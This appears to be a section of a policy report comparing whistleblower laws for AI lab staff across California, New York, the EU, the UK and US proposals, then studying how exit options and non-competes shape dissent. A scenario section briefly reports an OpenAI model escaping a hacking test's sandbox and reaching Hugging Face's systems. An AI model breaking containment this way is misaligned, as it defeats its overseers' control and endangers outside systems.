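| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible breaches of securities law | SEC staff | No term may impede a report | A penalty that only the SEC can seek |
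| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of serious AI incidents | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues | No contract may prevent a report | Damages, court orders and legal fees |
| New York's section 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Breaches of law and "substantial and specific" public dangers | Managers and public bodies | Bans retaliation, without expressly voiding terms | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
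| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others | Actual or very likely breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | The employer, authorities and sometimes the public | Workers can't sign the right away | Varies by country |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Employees and many contractors | Crimes, legal breaches and dangers to anyone's health or safety, among others | The employer, listed regulators and sometimes the press | Voids any term that blocks a protected report | Compensation with no upper limit |

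The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the only one of these laws written for AI. It has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve an AI system that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evades its developer's or user's control.

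If a lab has broken no law, SB 53 protects only a "covered employee" who reports a safety risk, meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That could include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. Any employee is protected when reporting a breach of the law, such as a lab's failure to follow its own published safety framework. Contractors, who often test models for labs, have neither protection. Lawmakers removed them from the bill before passing it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

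SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the lab must produce "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This requirement could decide a case in which both sides have plausible accounts. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

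The law is weaker on punishment. LawAI notes that the state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation. A company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers takes in that much in about ten minutes. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more, so enforcement falls mostly to employees.

Since 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law has protected workers who reasonably believe that their employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. Federal employees have had protection under almost the same phrase for decades. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that cuts to patrols had made a highway near Washington more dangerous, and the government fired her. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that her warning about the highway qualified,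 after considering how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm was. She got her job back the next year. New York's courts don't have to follow that decision, and New York's law, unlike the federal one, doesn't protect a worker who goes to a newspaper.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. The Directive protects workers who report a breach before it happens, if it is very likely to occur. It also protects people who disclose trade secrets if they reasonably believe that doing so is necessary to reveal the breach.

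British law voids any part of a contract that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Such a disclosure can be about a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law has been broken. The government is separately restricting NDAs. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (2026), published on November 24, promises that from January victims of crime may talk to anyone, including the media, even if they have signed an NDA. Employers will also be unable to use new agreements with workers to silence people who experience or see harassment at work. These changes concern misconduct towards people, so they won't help a Google DeepMind researcher who wants to discuss a dangerous model.

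### Three proposals in Congress

The United States has no general federal law that protects private-sector workers who warn of dangers that break no law. Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would fill that gap for AI. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call it the strongest of the current proposals. The bill uses the "substantial and specific" test, adds dangers to national security, and requires only that the worker's belief be reasonable. Workers could report to their employer or the government. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it was slow to decide, sue to get her job back and recover twice her lost pay. Her employer couldn't use a clause in her contract to force the dispute into private arbitration.

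In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment would also protect contractors. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act contains whistleblower protections too, but Sayidali and colleagues say it shares the same strengths only "to an extent".

None of the three proposals was law in early December 2026. The original bill had not passed, and the Great American AI Act was still a draft. Congress had almost finished the defence bill, according to POGO (2026), a government watchdog group, but the amendment would take effect only if the final text included it.

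### An engineer who expects an escape

Suppose an engineer is preparing to test how well an AI agent can hack. The agent will run in an isolated environment, but she believes it could break out. No one has broken the law yet. She tells her manager, who wants to go ahead. She then tells a regulator, and finally a journalist. Her worry is realistic. In 2026, an OpenAI model in a similar test escaped through an unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

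| | Manager | Regulator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | No | Only the SEC, and only about securities law | No |
| SB 53 | If she is a covered employee and the harm could be catastrophic | On the same conditions | No |
| New York | If the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, normally after she has tried telling her employer | No |
| EU | If a breach of the AI Act is very likely | On the same condition | If the authorities fail to act in time, or the danger is imminent |
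| UK | If she reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered | If the danger is within the regulator's remit and she reasonably believes her warning is substantially true | If she has told her employer, gains nothing personally and acts reasonably |
| Grassley's bill and the defence amendment | If the danger is substantial and specific | On the same condition | No |

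In California, whether the law protects her warning depends largely on what she thinks the agent would do after escaping. If it might shut down hospitals, she probably has a catastrophic risk to report. If it would more likely break into another company's servers and copy some files, the damage would have to exceed $1 billion, not counting any fall in share prices. The law's threshold for casualties can also exclude the greater danger. An accident with a 90% chance of killing 40 people falls below it, while one with a 1% chance of killing 1,000 might qualify, even though the first would cause 36 deaths on average and the second 10.

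She might have another way to report the problem. SB 53 requires the largest labs to comply with their published frameworks, so if her lab had promised to check the isolation of every test environment and skipped this one, any employee could report that as a breach. The more precisely a lab describes its precautions, the more its staff can safely report. Unfortunately, this also gives a lab a reason to keep its framework vague.

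EU law has a similar complication. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which under the Commission's code of practice include loss of control. Running the test in a poorly contained environment could breach that duty. But the Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission says the duty applies throughout a model's development, but the courts have not yet ruled on this. An engineer in Paris who gave a warning would therefore take a smaller risk if the agent ran on a model the lab already sold.

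In Britain, a tribunal might ask whether the danger was likely, which judges have taken to mean more probable than not. She could answer that running the test would certainly endanger people, even if the agent would probably stay contained. Finding a regulator may be harder, because none of those the law lists for workers to approach has general responsibility for AI. The Health and Safety Executive deals with dangers that businesses create for the public, but it has little reason to employ people who understand AI agents.

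The laws differ most when an employee talks to a journalist. If she works in San Francisco or New York, her NDA applies in full and the lab may fire her. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or lawyers, but not to the press, and only to report a suspected breach of the law. In London, the same conversation may be a protected disclosure because she told her manager first. In the EU, she would normally have to give the authorities three months to respond, and sometimes six, before going to the press. That would be too late if the test is next week, but she wouldn't have to wait if she reasonably believed the danger was imminent.

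The Great American AI Act draft would probably protect the engineer's first two reports, like Grassley's bill. If Congress enacts any of the three proposals, her protection for going to a regulator will no longer depend on how many deaths she expects, but she will still be taking a large risk if she goes to a journalist.

### What makes people report

Legal protection helps only if people use it, and many studies suggest that money and publicity also affect whether people report wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government often pays whistleblowers a share of what it recovers, but only 14% elsewhere. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

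Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) compared American courts that differed in how generously they interpreted a whistleblower reward law. Better rewards led to more lawsuits. The government also spent longer investigating them, and more of them ended in settlements, which suggests that the additional claims were not mostly frivolous.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions it collects, but only in cases worth more than $1 million, so a penalty the size of Foot Locker's would earn a whistleblower nothing. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the agency made 65 awards worth over $158 million in the year to September 2026, up from 48 awards worth about $60 million the year before. The 2026 awards averaged about $2.4 million, more than Kokotajlo expected to lose.

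Copying this system for AI safety would be difficult because there are few fines to share. SB 53 caps penalties for breaking its safety rules at $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, much less than many researchers hold in equity. A danger that breaks no law would bring no fine. A government that wanted to reward warnings about such dangers would have to pay for them directly, and neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill provides for that.

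Rewards may also matter less to people who are already alarmed. In an experiment by Feldman and Lobel (2010), more than 2,000 employees read about illegal conduct at work and predicted whether they would report it. Money made the most difference when people didn't think the conduct was very wrong. When they did, a sense of duty was often enough, and a small reward could make them less likely to report it. Someone who believes her lab is endangering the public probably resembles the people who thought the conduct was very wrong, though people don't always do what they predicted on a survey when their own job is at stake.

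Heese and Leonelli found that tips rose by about 15% after regulators issued press releases, though a count of tips doesn't show how many were accurate. The most likely reason for the rise is that people learned that the regulator existed and acted on tips. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised summaries of AI employees' reports every year. These summaries might have a similar effect if they show that the office followed up on some of the reports.

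Fear of retaliation is still a good reason to stay silent. In 82% of the cases in which Dyck and colleagues could identify the employee, she said that her employer had fired her, forced her out or significantly changed her duties. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that workers made more safety complaints to OSHA when their state raised unemployment benefits, which made losing a job less costly. Anti-retaliation laws work less directly, because they promise compensation after a dispute that may last years. An AI researcher could win such a dispute and still find that other labs were reluctant to hire her.

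### What labs promise their own staff

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Employees can report concerns to a manager, the legal team or an anonymous hotline. The policy forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. In mid-2025, OpenAI was still the only leading lab to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

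Anthropic took a narrower approach. Since October 2024, it has promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that staff can anonymously report possible company violations of the policy and will be protected from retaliation. Reports about the executive responsible for the policy can go to the board. xAI's 2025 risk framework states that employees may take concerns about imminent threats to public safety to the relevant government agencies.

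Governments now require or encourage some protections for workers who raise concerns. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell directors about reports every quarter. Directors and officers don't receive reports that accuse them. The EU's code of practice, which most leading labs have signed, commits signatories not to punish workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. It also says signatories should tell staff about their whistleblowing policy every year.

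A voluntary policy can cover more kinds of reports than the law does. The engineer could call OpenAI's hotline without deciding whether an escape would cost $1 billion. Raising the problem inside the lab is also the fastest way to stop a test, since her managers can postpone it that afternoon. Companies seem to benefit from listening, too. Stubben and Welch (2020), who studied internal reporting systems at American companies, found that firms with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines, though open-minded managers may partly explain both the reports and the better outcomes.

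An obvious weakness of these policies is that the company judges complaints about itself and can rewrite the rules. LawAI warns that managers may be able to guess who sent an anonymous report if only a few people can use a lab's channel, and that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying.

### Objections to wider protection

The most serious objection is that whistleblowers could spread dangerous details that labs have good reason to keep secret. The engineer, for example, may have to describe a flaw that hackers could use. This is a strong reason not to protect every disclosure to the press, since nobody can take back what a newspaper has printed, but a much weaker reason to stop her from telling a regulator in confidence. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. Regulators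 can still leak the reports and hackers can steal them, so any agency that receives them needs good security.

A regulator may also do nothing. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a lab has broken no law, so an engineer who reports a lawful danger could be protected from retaliation but still be ignored. The European approach, which allows her to go public after the authorities have had time to act, handles this better than a complete ban on public disclosure. It could still limit what she reveals, since she can tell a journalist that the lab ignored a warning about containment without explaining how the agent would get out.

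Employers also expect false alarms. Many staff at AI labs worry about risks that their colleagues think are remote, and a worker about to lose her job might file a report to protect herself. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) found some support for this concern in a laboratory experiment. When participants could get protection just by stating a belief, they made more true reports but also more false ones. Participants playing prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrent to wrongdoing. Requiring some supporting facts reduced the problem. The American and British laws already require the belief to be reasonable as well as sincere.

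The cost of a false alarm must also be weighed against the cost of missing a real flaw. Suppose checking a warning costs $100,000 and a missed flaw costs $10 million. Checking is worthwhile if more than 1 in 100 warnings is right. If 5 in 100 are right, checking all 100 costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of damage. But a small agency that can check only 20 will find one real flaw on average, unless it can pick out the most credible reports. The number of competent investigators may therefore matter as much as the wording of the statute.

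Labs also complain about the expense. Retaliation lawsuits take up managers' time, and a company might keep a poor performer because firing her would look like revenge. SB 53's demanding standard of proof makes companies more likely to do this. But the direct costs of a hotline, a yearly notice, monthly updates and a quarterly report to directors are small for companies of this size. They would be a greater burden on a start-up with ten staff, though only companies with more than $500 million in revenue must run an anonymous channel.

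## How the option to leave affects dissent inside a lab

An engineer who can't get her lab to take a danger seriously can resign, whether or not a law protects her warning. Her outside option, the best position she could take if she left, also affects how hard she argues while she is still there and how closely her managers listen.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. He began with Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people who would have complained loudest. Public money covered the lost fares, so managers hardly felt the loss.

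By this reasoning, making it easy to leave weakens dissent, because the most demanding critics leave first. But Hirschman also argued that managers take a complaint more seriously if the person making it might leave. Arguing is also safer for an employee with good alternatives, because being fired would harm her less. The hypothetical figures below show how both effects could play out among ten worried researchers.

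| How easy it is to leave | Leave | Stay | Speak up inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Fairly easy | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Very easy | 8 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose a lab has ten internal critics. When leaving is hard, all ten stay, but most are afraid to speak. When leaving is very easy, eight of them go and the remaining two speak freely. A small improvement in outside options could therefore increase dissent in a lab where leaving is hard and reduce it in one where leaving is already easy.

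Hirschman also pointed out that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose actions affect everyone, whereas a customer who gives up on a bad railway no longer suffers from it. He was thinking partly of American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in the hope of limiting the damage. Their colleagues learned to expect their objections and discount them, and Hirschman thought a public resignation might have achieved more. A researcher who leaves a lab over a dangerous model faces a similar choice, since the model could still affect her if the lab releases it.

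### Complaints when jobs are scarce

The best evidence on how outside job options affect speaking up comes from sexual harassment complaints. In anonymous surveys, at least 1 in 28 American workers reports experiencing harassment in a given year, but only 1 in 11,000 files a formal charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2022) tested whether fear of losing a job explains part of the gap.

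In their model, a worker compares what a complaint might achieve with what she would lose if her employer fired her for it. Leaving aside the harassment itself, her expected loss is

θ × [*w* − *q* × *w′* − (1 − *q*) × *b*]

Here θ is the chance of dismissal (say 0.3), *w* her current wage (100), *q* her chance of finding another job, *w′* the wage there (90), and *b* her unemployment benefit (10). If she has a 90% chance of finding another job, complaining costs her 5.4 on average. If the chance is 40%, it costs her 17.4, about three times as much, so she will stay silent about more of what happens to her.

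Nobody can count complaints that people didn't make, so Dahl and Knepper looked at the strength of the complaints that workers filed. If workers come forward only when the harassment is serious or easy to prove during periods of high unemployment, a larger share of charges should succeed in those periods. Using every sexual harassment charge filed with the EEOC from 2000 to 2016, they measured the share that ended in a settlement, some other benefit for the worker, or a finding of reasonable cause. That share rose by 0.5–0.7% of its usual level for each extra percentage point of unemployment, a small effect.

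A cut to unemployment benefits in North Carolina had a much larger effect. In July 2013, the state reduced the most a worker could claim from about $14,000 to $7,000 because its insurance fund was running out of money. The share of charges with merit then rose by 7 percentage points, from a base of 21%, relative to other Southern states. Dahl and Knepper estimate that workers filed 778 charges after the cut and would have filed about 307 more without it.

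That last figure is an inference, because the number of charges in North Carolina didn't fall noticeably compared with neighbouring states. Dahl and Knepper attribute this to employers tolerating more harassment once workers were afraid to complain, so charges over new incidents replaced some of those that workers no longer filed. The result also depends heavily on one state, although Georgia made a smaller cut and showed a similar pattern. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's finding that safety complaints rise with unemployment benefits supports the result. The *American Economic Review* published Dahl and Knepper's study in March 2026.

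These studies support the idea that a good outside option makes people speak up. They provide little evidence on whether it also removes critics, because the data don't show when someone quietly took a better job instead of complaining. The effect is probably a different size at AI labs. Harassment complaints come disproportionately from restaurants, hotels and shops, where a few weeks without pay can be a crisis. Most AI researchers have savings, and $7,000 in benefits wouldn't change their decision. But a harassed worker may gain a lot personally if her complaint succeeds, whereas a researcher who stops a dangerous launch shares the benefit with everyone and bears the risk of dismissal alone.

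### When firing a critic becomes expensive

Legal limits on dismissal also reduce the same expected loss, by making employers less likely to fire someone who speaks up. Most American employers can dismiss a worker at any time for almost any reason. State courts began to make an exception for dismissals that violate public policy in 1959, when a California court sided with a man fired for refusing to commit perjury. They later extended it to workers who claim compensation for an injury or report wrongdoing. Only California had the exception in 1970, but 42 states had it by 1990.

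Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, used a difference-in-differences comparison of states that adopted the exception at different times. Injury and illness rates fell by 11–13% in the adopting states, starting the year after adoption, and employers complied better with safety rules. Workers who can claim compensation without fear might take less care, but any such effect was too small to outweigh the improvement.

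State statutes against retaliation had less effect on average. Those protecting workers who filed compensation claims had no measurable effect on safety, and the benefit of whistleblower statutes was uncertain. Injuries fell more where the statutes carried heavy penalties. The court-made exception carried heavy penalties from the start because workers could win punitive damages, which are meant to punish the employer and can far exceed lost pay.

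An AI lab in California might therefore fear a lawsuit under the court-made exception more than SB 53's small fines for retaliation. But the state's courts require the public policy to be based on an existing law, so an engineer who warned of a dangerous but lawful test might not have a case.

The exception also reduced injuries more at unionised employers, and less in states whose laws weaken unions. Unions tell workers their rights and help them with claims, which makes the threat of a complaint more credible. AI labs have few union members. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly over the company's military work.

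### The threat to join Microsoft

OpenAI's employees successfully used an outside option in November 2023. The board, which controlled the company through a non-profit, dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on a Friday. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered him a job running a new AI subsidiary. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to follow him unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed their decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). In their letter, quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*, they wrote that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees".

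California does not enforce non-competes, which made the OpenAI staff's threat to move to Microsoft believable. If it did, OpenAI could have asked a court to keep them from moving, and many of them might have hesitated to sign the letter making the threat. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but using it risked leaving the company with almost no employees.

Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had changed sides and signed the staff letter. The option to leave gave staff a powerful voice, and they used it to protect a chief executive from the directors whose job was to oversee him. Hirschman's theory predicts that managers will listen to people who can leave, but it doesn't predict that those people will ask for more caution.

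It is impossible to know how many would actually have moved to Microsoft. Some were loyal to Altman, and many were angry that the board had explained so little. Employees were also expecting a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost them a lot of money. Once nearly everyone had signed, anyone who refused stood out. It is also unclear how much safety had to do with the dismissal. A law firm hired by the new board attributed it to a breakdown of trust, and OpenAI's summary of the findings said concerns about product safety were not the reason.

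A safety team can't easily copy this threat. Twenty safety researchers would have been 2.6% of OpenAI's staff, and a company can launch its next product more easily without them than without the engineers who build it. How well a threat to leave works depends on how much the company needs the people making it, which has little to do with whether they are right.

### OpenAI's safety leaders leave

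Six months later, Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was researching how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike said publicly that he had for some time disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023.

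Leike started at Anthropic two weeks after he resigned, and Sutskever founded his own lab, Safe Superintelligence, in June. A year-long non-compete would have prevented both from continuing the same research so soon. But Leike's outside options hadn't got his team the computing power while he was at OpenAI. His managers must have known that a rival would hire him, so either they didn't think his departure would hurt the lab much or they were prepared to lose him.

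OpenAI then broke up the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members to other groups. At the end of May it set up a board committee on safety and security that included Altman. He stepped down in September, when the company made the committee more independent. The resignations may have prompted these changes, but Vox had exposed OpenAI's exit agreements in the same week, so nobody can separate the effects. Nobody can know whether Leike would have won a later argument if he had stayed. His departure fits Hirschman's worry about losing the best critics, but he had already tried arguing inside the company.

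Outsiders learn much less from a resignation if the person leaving doesn't explain it. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and published the letter he had sent to his team. Gizmodo complained that the letter expressed deep concern without making clear what the concern was about. A reader couldn't tell whether Anthropic had done something wrong or Sharma simply wanted a different life.

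### Google DeepMind and the Pentagon

In 2026 several people at Google argued against its work for the US military, and some left when they failed. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind in the United States, described his attempt in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. He wrote a proposal for limits on government contracts and sent it to Demis Hassabis, then the lab's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. Managers had assured Turner that Google wouldn't sign the Pentagon's deal. It signed in April without the bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance that he wanted.

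Like Turner, around 600 Google employees reportedly opposed the agreement (Kanchwala, 2026, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*). That is a large number of people to sign a protest, but it is about 0.3% of the roughly 190,000 people employed by Google's parent company, compared with 97% of the workforce at OpenAI in 2023. In June, a Google director resigned over the military contracts (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*).

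In London, Sofia Liguori protested before she resigned. She stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, using sick leave and holiday, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. When she left in October, she sent colleagues a letter urging them to "stay human". Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, resigned the same month. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI, and that the company's oversight was too weak for it to develop superintelligence safely.

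Leaving let all of them speak more openly than most of their colleagues dared. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which two current DeepMind employees would talk only anonymously. One predicted that employees who cared about the original mission could leave and that people at the start of their careers would replace them, "a changing of the guard". The other said that many people with strong feelings about the issue had already left. Their accounts resemble what happened to Nigeria's railways, although two anonymous employees can't show how common such departures are.

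DeepMind's remaining critics also lost a possible ally when Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August after 27 years, during a wider change of leadership (Fortune, 2026). Dean had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its own dispute with the Pentagon, and Turner had lobbied him over lunch. He was founding a start-up, so his departure may have had little to do with the contract.

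The resignations don't seem to have changed the Pentagon contract. Turner thinks he may have made the Pentagon hesitate, but only people involved in the negotiations could confirm that. Google told the BBC that it had a consistent process for reviewing such agreements and safe channels for employees' concerns. The later dispute over DeepMind's non-disparagement clause did lead the company to change its terms for new staff. The published accounts don't give Liguori's or Kirsch's non-compete terms, so it isn't clear how much they gave up by leaving.

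### Non-competes and a small number of labs

An employee with a non-compete can still resign in protest, but she has fewer options afterward. In Dahl and Knepper's model, the non-compete lowers *q*, her chance of finding another job, for as long as it lasts. More critics might then stay at the lab, but each would have more to fear from speaking up.

Non-competes also give a lab less reason to keep a dissenter. A lab that fires an experienced researcher normally risks her joining a competitor, which is a good reason to tolerate her complaints. That risk is smaller if a non-compete keeps her out of rival labs for a year. Massachusetts partly addresses this by refusing to enforce non-competes against people dismissed without cause, though this also gives employers a reason to look for a cause.

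Researchers in California have no such restriction, but they may still have few places to go. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and researchers must work for one of them to study those models from the inside. Equitable Growth, an American research organisation, notes that workers can fear retaliation more when they have few alternative employers.

Suppose each rival lab has a 40% chance of making an offer to a researcher who publicly criticised her last employer. With five rivals deciding independently, her chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 92%. With two, it is 64%. But labs may not decide independently. If they all dislike the same thing about her, such as her willingness to talk to journalists, her chance could be close to 40% however many labs there are.

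An employee who wants to leave a lab may also find the same fault at the alternatives. Hirschman pointed out that competing firms with similar defects can exchange unhappy customers, each gaining about as many as it loses, so none has a reason to improve. Someone who left Google over its Pentagon contract would find that OpenAI had one too, although Turner thought OpenAI's restrictions were somewhat stronger. She could look for a job at a university or an independent tester, but would probably earn less and lose direct access to unreleased models.

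### Dismissal as the lab's answer

OpenAI has twice faced public disputes over whether it fired someone for raising concerns. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a harmless safety document with outside researchers for feedback, and that managers were already unhappy with him because he had sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his firing.

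The second dispute is over the executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination, which she denies. She led the product policy team and had opposed a planned version of ChatGPT that would hold sexual conversations with adults. She worried that the company couldn't reliably keep teenagers from using it. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to the issues she had raised.

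Both companies and critics can misuse such cases. An employee may raise an awkward concern and also break a rule, and a company may punish one person for a breach it would tolerate from another. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced its rules selectively, because information about how it treated similar conduct by people who hadn't complained is private.

Colleagues also have to decide whether to speak up without knowing why OpenAI fired the executive. If a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that it was for the executive's objections, she will probably raise her estimate of θ, her own risk of dismissal. So even a justified dismissal can frighten other people into silence. A lab could reduce this effect by having an independent investigator examine any dismissal that follows a safety complaint, and by publishing at least the conclusion.

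### The same worry in London and San Francisco

Suppose two researchers each learn that their lab will release a model in four weeks, before anyone has finished testing whether it could help make a biological weapon. One works in London and has a three-month notice period and a six-month non-compete, while the other works in San Francisco and has neither.

| Step | London | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
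| She objects to her manager | The law protects her if she reasonably believes the release is likely to endanger people | The law protects her if the danger could be catastrophic and managing such risks is part of her job |
| She threatens to join a rival | The rival would have to wait up to nine months | The rival could have her on Monday |
| The lab dismisses her | It normally owes her three months' pay, and the non-compete then begins | It can end her job and pay that day, but she can start at a rival at once |
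| She resigns | The lab can put her on garden leave, so she misses the remaining arguments about the release | She can leave at once or keep arguing for as long as the lab lets her stay |
| She criticises the release publicly | Her contract may forbid it, subject to whistleblowing law | Her NDA still applies, and so does any non-disparagement clause she signed |

The San Francisco researcher can make the stronger threat, because she might soon be competing against her lab. The London researcher has stronger protection against dismissal, particularly if her concern falls just short of California's definition of a catastrophe. If her lab dismisses her without the notice it owes her, it breaks her contract, and a 1909 House of Lords decision, *General Billposting v Atkinson*, normally frees her from her non-compete. But a lab that gives proper notice can usually hold her to the non-compete,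 even if a tribunal later finds the dismissal unfair.

Their financial risk depends on whether the London lab pays during the non-compete. Suppose both earn $600,000 a year. The San Francisco researcher has a 20% chance of dismissal and would need two months to find a new job, so speaking up costs her an average of 0.2 × $100,000 = $20,000. The London researcher has a 10% chance of dismissal but would go six months without pay after her notice, for an average cost of 0.1 × $300,000 = $30,000. If her lab pays her throughout, as Google DeepMind reportedly tends to, she would lose no salary if dismissed, but she would still lose nine months of work in her field, which may matter more to someone who thinks the next few models will be the most dangerous yet.

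Either researcher could lose much more if she is a foreigner on a work visa. Holders of an American H-1B visa, including many technology workers, generally have up to 60 days after their job ends to find a new employer or leave the country. Britain usually allows sponsored workers about the same time. Garden leave delays the deadline because she is still employed, but a six-month non-compete that starts afterwards would continue past the deadline. She would then have about two months to find a sponsor that doesn't compete with her old lab, such as a university.

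## Where mobile researchers gather

Researchers who can move freely may spread out among many labs or gather at one. If they gather at one, the other labs will have fewer people who can test a model properly, but the public will still be exposed to the models those labs release.

Talent can spread when an unhappy researcher accepts a rival's offer or a famous one starts a company. David Silver, who helped create the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind and raised $1.1 billion for a London start-up, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Few safety researchers could raise that much, so most who want to study the best models have to join a company that already builds them.

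Researchers gather at the same labs for other reasons too. The richest labs offer the highest pay and the most computing power, and early employees can become very rich from shares in a company that may soon go public. Researchers also want strong colleagues, so each good hire makes a lab more attractive to the next. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, and two more AlphaFold researchers soon followed him. By August, 13 of the 29 researchers who wrote the AlphaFold2 paper had left DeepMind.

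### Inventors who left Michigan

Non-competes can push people out of a region as well as hold them in a job. An engineer who had worked at an internet-search company in New York said his non-compete "is the only reason I'm working in California today". When he got an offer from a competitor's nearby office, his employer threatened to sue, and the competitor moved the job to California.

*Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015), which includes his story, tested whether such moves are common. It compared inventors in Michigan, which accidentally repealed its ban on non-competes in 1985, with similar inventors in ten states that still refused to enforce them. The study counted a move when an inventor's successive patents named different employers in different states, and looked at moves into states that didn't enforce non-competes.

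| Share of patents that reveal such a move | Before the repeal | After the repeal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.24% | 0.32% | 1.35 |
| Comparison states | 0.20% | 0.13% | 0.68 |

The first ratio is twice the second, so the repeal seems to have roughly doubled the rate at which Michigan inventors left for states that don't enforce non-competes. Moves from Michigan to states that enforce them fell. The result held when California was excluded, whose technology boom might have attracted people anyway. Inventors in Ohio, which had similar economic troubles, did not leave in the same way. Michigan companies also did not transfer more of their own inventors to other states, which non-competes don't affect.

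The evidence is weaker than these checks suggest. The reported averages imply only about 50 such moves in the whole matched sample, about 20 of them from Michigan. Much of the gap also comes from the fall in the comparison states, and the method assumes that Michigan would have had the same fall without the repeal.

Marx and his colleagues concluded that Michigan lost its best inventors. Their evidence is convincing for inventors with an above-average number of collaborators, whose rate of leaving Michigan rose from 0.21% to 0.51%, while the rate for the rest fell slightly. The evidence is less convincing for inventors whose patents were highly cited. Their rate rose only from 0.27% to 0.31%, a smaller increase than among Michigan's other inventors, and they stand out mainly because highly cited inventors in other states moved much less than before. The pattern was clearer when the researchers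 dropped California and Connecticut from the comparison, but that left even fewer moves to analyze.

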